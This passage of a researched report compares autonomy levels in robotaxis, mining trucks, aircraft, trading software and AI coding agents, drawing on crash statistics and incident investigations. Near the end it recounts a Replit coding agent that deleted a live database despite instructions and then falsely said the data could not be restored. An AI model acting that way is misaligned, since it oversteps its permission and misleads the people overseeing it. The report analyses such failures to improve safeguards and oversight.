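| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

Chance can't explain differences this large, but the corrections could be wrong. Without the allowance for unreported human crashes, for example, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such allowance for crashes involving serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those two comparisons probably slightly understate its cars' advantage.

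The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them another driver probably hit the Waymo.

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. In it, Waymo's vehicles had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and did not do significantly worse in any crash type.

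### An independent count

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its own analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It addressed the reporting problem by removing minor robotaxi crashes instead of adding unreported human crashes.

The three researchers began with 1,692 reports from all US operators for 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents, and then excluded those that were off public roads, under manual control or not really crashes, which left 736 with usable descriptions. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They concluded that only 22% would have been reported. The rest included many light touches that a human driver would have ignored.

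Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often.

The results varied by city. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different years, and IIHS included crashes that only damaged property. They probably also differ because IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo compared itself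 with drivers in the busy districts where its taxis work. A company benchmarking its own fleet also has to choose which drivers to compare it with, and that choice can change the result more than the statistical method does.

### The objections to Waymo's figures

Zipper argued in a Bloomberg essay, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026), that the safety case was unproven and that there are many better ways to prevent road deaths. A common complaint was that Waymo had done most of the research itself. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* granted that outside evaluators would be more credible, but noted that anyone could use the data. IIHS has since done so, though Teoh and colleagues still had to get the mileage from Waymo because no national rule requires operators to publish it.

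Another objection is that many of the taxis are empty and so carry nobody who could be hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least one person inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among fairly severe crashes, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty robotaxi, 44% of those with an occupied one and 66% of those with a human driver. Leaving out the empty cars reduced the gap between robotaxis and human drivers by about 42%.

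Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to anyone, inside or outside the car, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is sitting behind them. Airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes, which shows that most of the improvement isn't due to empty seats. The reply doesn't address efficiency, though. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 carried no passenger. If a taxi drives two miles for each mile that a passenger would have driven, an 82% reduction per mile becomes a 64% reduction per passenger mile. The taxi also uses energy and road space on the empty mile. Human taxi drivers have empty miles too, so a comparison with them would be more favorable to Waymo.

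Critics also ask which humans Waymo should be compared with, because the average includes drunk drivers and people driving old cars without modern safety features. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which covered insurance claims over 25 million miles, therefore also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these newer cars, only slightly smaller differences than in the comparison with all cars.

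Professional drivers may be a harder test. A New York report by a Hunter College research programme and the campaign group Open Plans concluded that Waymo's rate of fatal or serious crashes was 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire drivers. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, replied that Waymo's rate was based on three crashes. In one of them, a human driver travelling at 98 mph hit a line of stopped cars, one of which then bumped an empty Waymo. Without that crash, the ratio would be 1.0. Removing blameless crashes from only one side would be unfair, but three crashes are too few to support the 1.5 figure anyway. They are consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true ratio could be between about 0.3 and 4.4. For-hire drivers in New York also face different streets from those in Phoenix.

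Waymo has not yet driven far enough to show whether its cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told The New Republic (*Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*) that "no one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet" and that Waymo would need about a billion miles. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to report deaths separately. Americans have about 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had about three in the distance Waymo has covered, and even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence of a lower death rate.

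None of these results applies to other operators. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes an industry without a common standard of measurement, and the crash reports are easy to misread. Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver when a car is driverless, but its former competitor Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that counting only "none" as driverless gives 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other operators. Tow-aways are also a misleading sign of severity, because operators collect a car that can't resume driving by itself even if the damage is slight. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle was.

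NHTSA also raised the threshold for reporting minor crashes in June 2025, so the number of reports can fall even if the driving doesn't change. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every crash description will become impractical as fleets grow. Jang used a language model to read the descriptions, but the model assigned the right type of crash only 74% of the time.

Waymo's figures also apply only to the operating domain it chose. The cities where it has collected them have no appreciable snow, and the comparison excludes freeways. Its cars may well match this record elsewhere, but these figures can't establish that.

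### How many people are behind the taxis

Waymo (2026) reported having about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Goodall estimated that a fully automated country would need one for every 600 cars on the road, so Waymo had about 14 times as many agents per car, or more if some of its fleet was parked. Filling 70 posts around the clock takes roughly 300 full-time workers. That is still far fewer than one driver per car, but it excludes the people who clean, charge and repair the cars.

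The staffing figure does not show how often the cars need help. Waymo's fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour. If every request took five minutes, as Goodall assumed, 70 agents working without pause could answer one request for every 28 miles. If most requests took ten seconds, they could answer about one for every mile. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles need help, and all seven refused to say, as his office reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether autonomy is improving or whether the companies are hiring enough people to make up for its limits.

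Waymo's agents answer questions and suggest what the car might do, but the car drives itself and can reject their suggestions. In rare cases, some US staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, though Waymo told Markey that this had happened only in training, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, which J3016 would class as remote driving rather than remote assistance.

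Half of Waymo's agents work abroad and hold local driving licences. Markey's office objects to this because traffic rules differ between countries and because the connection is slower, with an average one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for overseas staff and 150 for those in the US. A car at 25 mph travels nearly 3 metres in 250 milliseconds. That delay would be a serious problem for someone steering the car, but it matters much less for someone advising a stopped car, unless the scene changes while the agent is looking at it. Several companies told Markey that a car that loses its connection goes to a safe state, typically at the side of the road.

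The licence question may matter more than the delay, because a car can act on bad advice. Federal investigators found that a Waymo passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it wrong information, although all seven companies said their systems would ignore dangerous instructions. Agents can therefore cause exceptions as well as handle them, and the number of agents doesn't measure the quality of their answers.

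### Conditional driving systems

Carmakers withdrew the best-known conditional systems for private cars while driverless taxis expanded. Mercedes-Benz and BMW were the first to get approval for such systems in Europe, according to the transport news site Movemnt. Both companies' systems let the driver look away from the road, but only under narrow conditions.

| System | What the company did | Reasons reported |
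|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Sold it in the US from late 2023; suspended it in January 2026 | Cost, limited use, changes of supplier |
| BMW Personal Pilot | Is dropping it from the updated 7 Series in 2026 | Too little demand to make a profit |
| Stellantis AutoDrive | Shelved it in 2025 | – |

Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes had suspended Drive Pilot, and TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* gives the company's reasons. S&P Global (2026), which covers all three carmakers, reports that the feature cost €6,000 to €7,000 and disappointed customers by regularly switching itself off. Road conditions and geography still limited Drive Pilot after Mercedes raised its top speed in Germany to 95 km/h.

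Buyers hesitated because each hour of use was expensive. A driver who pays €6,500 and uses the system for two hours a week over five years pays about €13 for each hour of looking away from the road, and still can't sleep during that time. If rain, roadworks and speed limits reduce use to half an hour a week, the price rises to about €50 an hour.

Some evidence suggests that the weakness lies in these early products and not in conditional autonomy itself. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is developing a successor for speeds up to 81 mph, which would cover most motorway driving. Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said in March 2026 that the company would return to conditional driving if a viable business model emerged. But Mercedes is also working on a driverless Level 4 car, with trials in Abu Dhabi. Once a conditional system can handle every urgent situation at motorway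 speed, the ability to park itself may be worth more to customers than anything else engineers could add. For now, Mercedes is selling American buyers of the new S-Class a "Level 2++" system, which leaves the driver responsible for watching the road.

This is limited evidence about factories and refineries. Car owners buy conditional autonomy to free up their time, and it frees little. A plant already pays an operator to be there, so a controller that runs two valves and occasionally needs help can be worthwhile even if the operator never leaves the control room.

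### Partial automation in insurance data

Far more cars have partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches. In July 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported little evidence that partial automation in BMW and Nissan cars reduced insurance claims, as would be expected if shared control made driving safer.

BMWs with automatic emergency braking had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, according to Edmunds's summary of the results. Adding adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, increased the reduction to 25%. Adding lane centring as well, which makes the system partially automated, barely changed that figure.

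Insurance claims are an imprecise measure of partial automation's effect on safety, because most come from low-speed bumps on streets where drivers seldom use it. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore used police reports from 17 states and counted only rear-end and lane-departure crashes. She separated motorways from other roads, since any benefit from partial automation should be greatest on motorways, where people use it. Nissan Rogues with emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes than those without it, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer. Cars with partial automation did better still, but they may also have been newer or better equipped in other ways, and neither study could establish whether the system was on at the time of the crash.

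The police reports cover crashes from 2013 to 2022, and newer systems may perform differently. Later evidence strengthens the case for simpler features. Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) reports that a Highway Loss Data Institute study of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 found that emergency braking, lane-departure prevention and automatic high beams reduced claims, and that the benefit grew as Mazda combined and updated them. With features like these, the driver keeps driving and has less opportunity to become disengaged.

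## Investigations of failures at each level

Crash rates and insurance claims count failures, but they don't show how a failure develops. Investigators can often reconstruct that from recordings, sometimes to a hundredth of a second. In the cases described here, an exception led to harm in one or more of five ways:

- The machine did not recognise the exception, so it neither handled it nor asked for help.
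- The machine handed over too late, or too abruptly, for a person to recover.
- The machine went to a supposedly safe state that did harm.
- One cause made many machines need help at once, which overwhelmed their supervisors.
- The machine kept acting wrongly, and nobody had an effective way to stop it.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had designed the car's system to do all the driving on a mapped route, but the operator in the driver's seat had to monitor it throughout, as a driver must under partial automation.

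NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives the sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
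| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The classification returns to "other", and the software plans a path around her |
| 1.2 | The classification returns to "bicycle", now in the car's path, and steering around it is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

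The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's classification changed. The woman's classification kept changing, so the software never predicted her path across the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing this way, so the situation was foreseeable.

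After Uber's software found that a crash was imminent, it took no action for one second. Uber had added this delay to stop false alarms from causing violent braking, and the operator got no signal when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, not merely to reduce the speed of impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other. In a later track test, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it. Volvo's system would have been the kind of separate interlock that could protect the haul truck from an unrecognised rock.

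The operator was the last safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for nearly a third of the trip, once for 26.5 seconds. The alarm came too late to help her, since drivers in takeover experiments needed 2.7 seconds on average to take control. But the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin responding, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

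It also held Uber partly responsible. The company had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier, rarely watched the recordings from its cabin cameras, and had no adequate measures against complacency. Blaming the operator is fair but incomplete, because Uber had made her the only working safeguard. Better software would have made her job even harder, because rare failures are easier to miss.

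Afterwards, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history, removed the one-second delay and put a second operator back in the car. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, which suggests that the conflict between the two systems was not hard to solve.

### Collisions on mine roads

People can also miss an exception because they cannot see what a machine is about to do. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a night shift at an open-pit mine. A control-room operator directed a driverless haul truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but the mine had not signposted it or marked it on the ground.

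A water cart with a driver was coming the other way. The driver did not recognise the truck's assigned path until the truck was about to turn, then tried to get out of the way. The vehicles collided, causing significant damage, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Weekly incident summary* (2025), which circulated the case to mines in another state.

The truck had high autonomy, and nobody was in the cab to take over. The cart's driver was best placed to avoid the collision but was the only one without the map. A more capable truck might have yielded, but putting up a signpost would have cost less.

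Rain caused two driverless trucks to collide at BHP's Jimblebar mine in 2019. According to the regulator's account in AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, an unloaded truck lost traction during a storm and slid into the path of a loaded one. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* reports that the trucks were travelling at 14 and 27 km/h and that nobody was hurt because no workers were nearby. The state's code of practice at the time gave little guidance on heavy rain beyond suspending operations "during adverse weather". That limit works only if a person or sensor determines that the road is too slippery before a truck's wheels slip, because a slipping truck is already outside its operating domain.

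### The handover on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its autopilot was conventional automation, not AI, and the crew had to monitor it throughout, but the accident is relevant to conditional autonomy because it began with a sudden handover from the autopilot to the crew.

On Air France Flight 447, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The French investigators, the BEA, traced the crash to the resulting "temporary inconsistency between the measured airspeeds" (quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report*, 2012). The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode with fewer protections against pilots' mistakes. The captain had already left the cockpit, so two copilots had to fly by hand without a reliable speed reading.

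The pilots of Air France Flight 447 destabilised the aircraft with their control inputs. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft had left the range of conditions in which it could fly normally. A stall warning, which means that the wings are losing lift, sounded continuously for 54 seconds. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and neither had training in flying by hand at high altitude. The descent from 35,000 feet to the ocean took four and a half minutes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

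Unlike Uber's software, the autopilot responded to the exception at once. The copilots also had far more time than a standby driver, but they did not understand the problem and lacked practice at the task. This fits Bainbridge's warning about fading skills, although it is a single accident and the copilots had never had the relevant training.

An aircraft cannot stop and wait, but its autopilot could in principle keep flying for a while after alerting the crew to take over, as a Level 3 car keeps driving. It could hold the wings level and engine power steady while the crew worked out what had failed. Designers would have to show that this is safe with faulty speed readings, which caused the autopilot to disconnect.

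### The Cruise robotaxi and the choice of a safe state

At higher levels, the machine has to find a safe state by itself, and it can choose the wrong one. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise had hired, analyzed the crash (Cruise, 2024). The pedestrian landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her. The taxi began braking 0.25 seconds before the impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

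The taxi stopped 1.8 seconds later, but it caused additional harm when it then pulled over. Cruise had designed it to respond to a collision either by making an emergency stop and staying there or by pulling over to the outermost lane, away from traffic. It pulled over because the software had lost track of the pedestrian's position and determined that something had struck the taxi's side.

The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map marked the edge of the lane incorrectly, so the software did not classify the position as a stopping place. The taxi set off again and reached 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath. A side camera showed her lower legs the whole time, and the software detected them briefly but never identified or tracked them. The taxi stopped only because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Otherwise,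 the taxi could have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block.

Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on. Cruise's remote staff could not do this in a driver's place. One of them, who saw the recording sent from the taxi, recalled that the taxi "was already pulling over to the side".

Pulling over is usually sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But moving could injure someone under the car, so the right choice depends on which risk is greater. Suppose that after an unexplained impact there is a 1 in 100 chance that a person is under the car, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that another vehicle will hit the car if it stays where it is. If the two outcomes are equally harmful, moving is 100 times as dangerous as staying. After a minor fault with no impact, there is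 almost no chance that anyone is under the car, so moving is safer. A designer therefore needs different safe states for different exceptions, and the machine has to identify the exception correctly to choose between them.

When it can't, the default should probably be the action that is easiest to reverse. A stopped car, for example, can still pull over after someone has looked underneath. But stopping would be wrong on a railway crossing or beside a fire.

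A safe state also has to last, and people nearby have to be able to recognise it. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes two driverless haul trucks that stopped, as their designers intended, when a communications trailer failed. The mine sent two operators to recover the trucks manually, but both trucks drove forward as the operators tried to board. Nobody was hurt. A truck waiting for a signal can look the same from the ground as one that is switched off. WorkSafe WA recommended that mines clearly define the states in which people may approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field.

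### Waymo's taxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic signals across the city. Waymo's taxis, which have high autonomy, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

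The taxis handled the power cut fairly well at first and passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. As it lasted into the evening, more of them sent requests for confirmation, according to Waymo's testimony in The Voice of San Francisco, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. The taxis waited where they were, often at intersections.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) gives figures that Waymo disclosed. The 829 taxis in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, nearly two each, and in 96% of these cases the taxi eventually drove on by itself. The county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) reports that people had to retrieve taxis by hand at least 63 times. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled taxis seems to be a count of stops, not vehicles.

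Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm, but most of the reports to the city came between 6 and 8 pm, because a taxi that no longer accepts passengers can still block a road. One taxi blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the taxis off the road.

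The roughly 70 agents that Waymo reported two months later would have needed about 24 minutes to answer all 829 taxis if every taxi had asked for help at once and each answer took two minutes, even if the agents ignored every other city. The emergency line was the intended backup, but the same power cut overloaded it too. Koopman, the self-driving safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the same line during another emergency and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

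The city could not fully separate the effect of the taxis from that of the power cut. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and most were unrelated to Waymo. But the SFMTA believes its 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars are an undercount, because its staff were too busy to record them all. Waymo declined to tell a city hearing how long its taxis had blocked traffic.

Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional power cut so that taxis "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, its product director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should shorten the queue for remote assistance more cheaply than hiring hundreds of agents for a rare event. But it also removes a human check from every dark intersection, so any flaw in how the software handles them would affect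 the whole fleet at once.

### Knight Capital and a deleted database

Software can do damage far faster than a vehicle. On 1 August 2012, the stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained how this happened in an October 2013 order against the company.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges without anyone approving each trade. Before the market opened that day, the company had installed new code on only seven of its eight servers. The new code reused an old software setting. On the eighth server, this setting started a function that Knight had stopped using years before. The function no longer kept track of how much of an order it had already filled, so it kept sending more orders. While processing 212 customer orders, the router made about four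 million trades.

Knight's systems sent 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began, but the company had not set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the losses started, Knight had no clear procedure for shutting the router down. Its engineers tried to find the fault while the system was still trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then started the old function too. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking controls that would have blocked orders beyond preset limits. Such controls would have acted as an interlock, because they would have blocked those orders whatever the cause of the error.

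An AI agent caused a smaller loss in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. It nevertheless ran commands that erased the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it.

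This account comes from Lemkin's public posts and Replit's response, not from an official investigation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the deletion should not have been possible. The company said it would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

Lemkin thought he was the approver, but the agent had the technical permission to delete the database, and the only safeguard was a written instruction. Separating the databases is a much stronger safeguard because it works whether or not the agent follows instructions. The false report about recovery also shows why someone investigating an agent's mistake should check the system itself before relying on the agent's explanation.

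Knight's router and Replit's agent both ran without supervision, as a system with high autonomy does, but neither had high autonomy in the full sense because neither could detect its own failure and reach a safe state.

### Which failures each level removes and adds

| Failure | Person monitoring | Conditional | High | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception not recognised | An attentive person may catch it | Nobody has to be watching | Often nobody is there to catch it | Same, in a wider range of conditions |
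| Handover too late or too abrupt | Likely if attention lapses | The main weakness | Removed for urgent exceptions | Removed |
| Wrong safe state | Person chooses | Person usually chooses | Machine chooses | Machine chooses |
| Supervisors overwhelmed | Unlikely with one person per machine | Dangerous if people share machines | Machines wait, but may block others | Few requests, but shared software faults remain |
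| No effective stop | Person at the controls can stop it | Person can stop it after noticing | Needs a remote stop or interlock | Needs a remote stop or interlock |

For fast machines, the step from monitoring to conditional autonomy looks the least attractive. It removes the duty to watch, which was the last safeguard in the Tempe crash, but still relies on a person to take over when the machine reaches its limit. This reliance matters less in a slow process, where an operator has minutes to respond.

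High autonomy removes the urgent handover to a human. Nobody had to suddenly take the wheel of a Waymo during the power cut, and the stalled taxis mostly caused delay. But designers must work out safe states in advance, even for situations they may not have imagined, and the company must have enough people or lay-bys for when many machines stop at once.

Full autonomy would further reduce requests for human help, but people have less reason to keep a stop button ready for a machine designed never to need them. Such a machine would also work in more varied conditions, where it is harder to test whether the machine detects every exception.

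An independent interlock can help at every level, as the Tempe and Knight cases suggest. An interlock for the Cruise taxi would have been harder to design, because it would have needed its own way to detect a person under the car.

### What case reports cannot count

These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate because, like Endsley's list of aircraft accidents, they leave out successes, such as test drivers who looked up in time and trucks that stopped correctly in the rain.

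Counts of investigation reports don't show which autonomy level is safer unless we also know how long the systems ran. Suppose investigators publish ten reports on conditional systems that ran for a million hours, and five on systems with high autonomy that ran for 100,000 hours. The conditional systems had 10 failures per million hours, while the systems with high autonomy had 50. Fleet-wide records like Waymo's can supply the missing hours or miles, although they contain little information about causes.

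Another problem with counting the mechanisms in case reports is that most accidents have several causes. The Tempe crash could count as an unrecognised exception, a late alarm or a missing interlock, and fixing any one of these might have saved the pedestrian. If an analyst assigns each accident a single cause, the totals will depend on how the analyst chose it.

Companies also control much of the evidence. More than 100 Cruise employees knew that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian before the company briefed regulators the day after the crash. In those briefings, Cruise played or tried to play the full video but did not point out the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead the regulators, but the firm did not interview them. California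 suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars three weeks after the crash.

A single well-documented case can still justify a change in design. Cruise's chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case", and the company kept its fleet running because it considered the data insufficient to justify a shutdown. The crash was the first time in more than five million miles that one of its cars had injured a pedestrian, which is some evidence that such crashes were rare. But the software would have made the same mistake in the same situation, and engineers did not need a second crash to start correcting it.

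## How much autonomy companies give AI agents

Developers' usage logs help show how much freedom agents usually get, which a single incident such as the Replit deletion can't. The logs record how long an agent ran, what it did and when a person stepped in. Surveys report what managers say they permit.

### Anthropic's usage logs

The most detailed study of such logs is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. Part of its data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where researchers can follow a whole session from the user's request to the result. The rest comes from the interface that thousands of other companies use to build Claude into their products. The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls from this interface, each a single action such as a command or a message, but could not link them into sessions. Privacy rules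 kept the researchers from reading the calls, so Claude classified them.

In Claude Code, a turn starts when Claude begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived.

Turn length rose smoothly, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic concludes that its models could already have worked alone for longer than users let them. That is plausible, but turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn and a stuck agent may run for a long time. Records from Anthropic's own staff show a similar trend. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success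 rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### From approving to interrupting

By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic attributes both changes to a switch in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is a shift from a computer that needs approval to one that acts unless someone objects.

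Many of the extra interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes, although Anthropic interprets them as a sign of active monitoring. Users interrupted to supply missing context or a correction in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had enough help to continue alone in 7%. Experienced users may also attempt harder work, which needs more input. Above all, the logs don't record errors that nobody noticed.

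The comparison also does not separate the effect of learning from differences between users. It includes only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the coding agent from the start.

Claude also stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 12% it lacked a password or other access, and in 11% it asked for approval for an action. Such a stop, like a vehicle's takeover request, depends on the system detecting that it needs help, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

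A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for users who knew more about the subject, perhaps because experts can specify a larger job in a single instruction.

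### Irreversible actions

Of the tool calls from other companies' products, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But a customer may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

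The 0.8% is the share of individual actions that are irreversible, and most jobs take many actions. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a job of 50 actions would have a one-in-three chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so some companies' agents would take them often and others' almost never.

People were less involved in complex work, where errors would be hardest to find afterwards. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, but only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

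Claude also scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and few groups scored high on both. Automatic cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The riskiest group, hidden code for stealing access keys, was probably mostly security tests.

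Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, partly because a long coding job produces many calls and so had more chances to enter the sample. Developers can test code and usually restore an earlier version. The low share of irreversible actions is therefore a poor guide to what agents would do in a bank or a chemical plant.

### How often users approve

Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a security newsletter article, gives a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests. The figure does not appear in Anthropic's autonomy study, and by itself it is weak evidence of how carefully people check. Suppose 5 of every 100 requests should be refused. A careful user who refuses those five and two harmless ones has a 93% approval rate, but so does a careless user who refuses seven at random and, on average, stops about one bad request in 14.

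Developers have started to replace many of these requests with automatic checks. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, lets most routine commands run because they are on an approved list or confined to a sandbox, a closed-off area where they can do little damage. A separate program, called a classifier, reviews the actions that need judgement and blocks about 4% of them. When it blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way to proceed without involving the user. The user is interrupted in only about 7% of chats in this mode.

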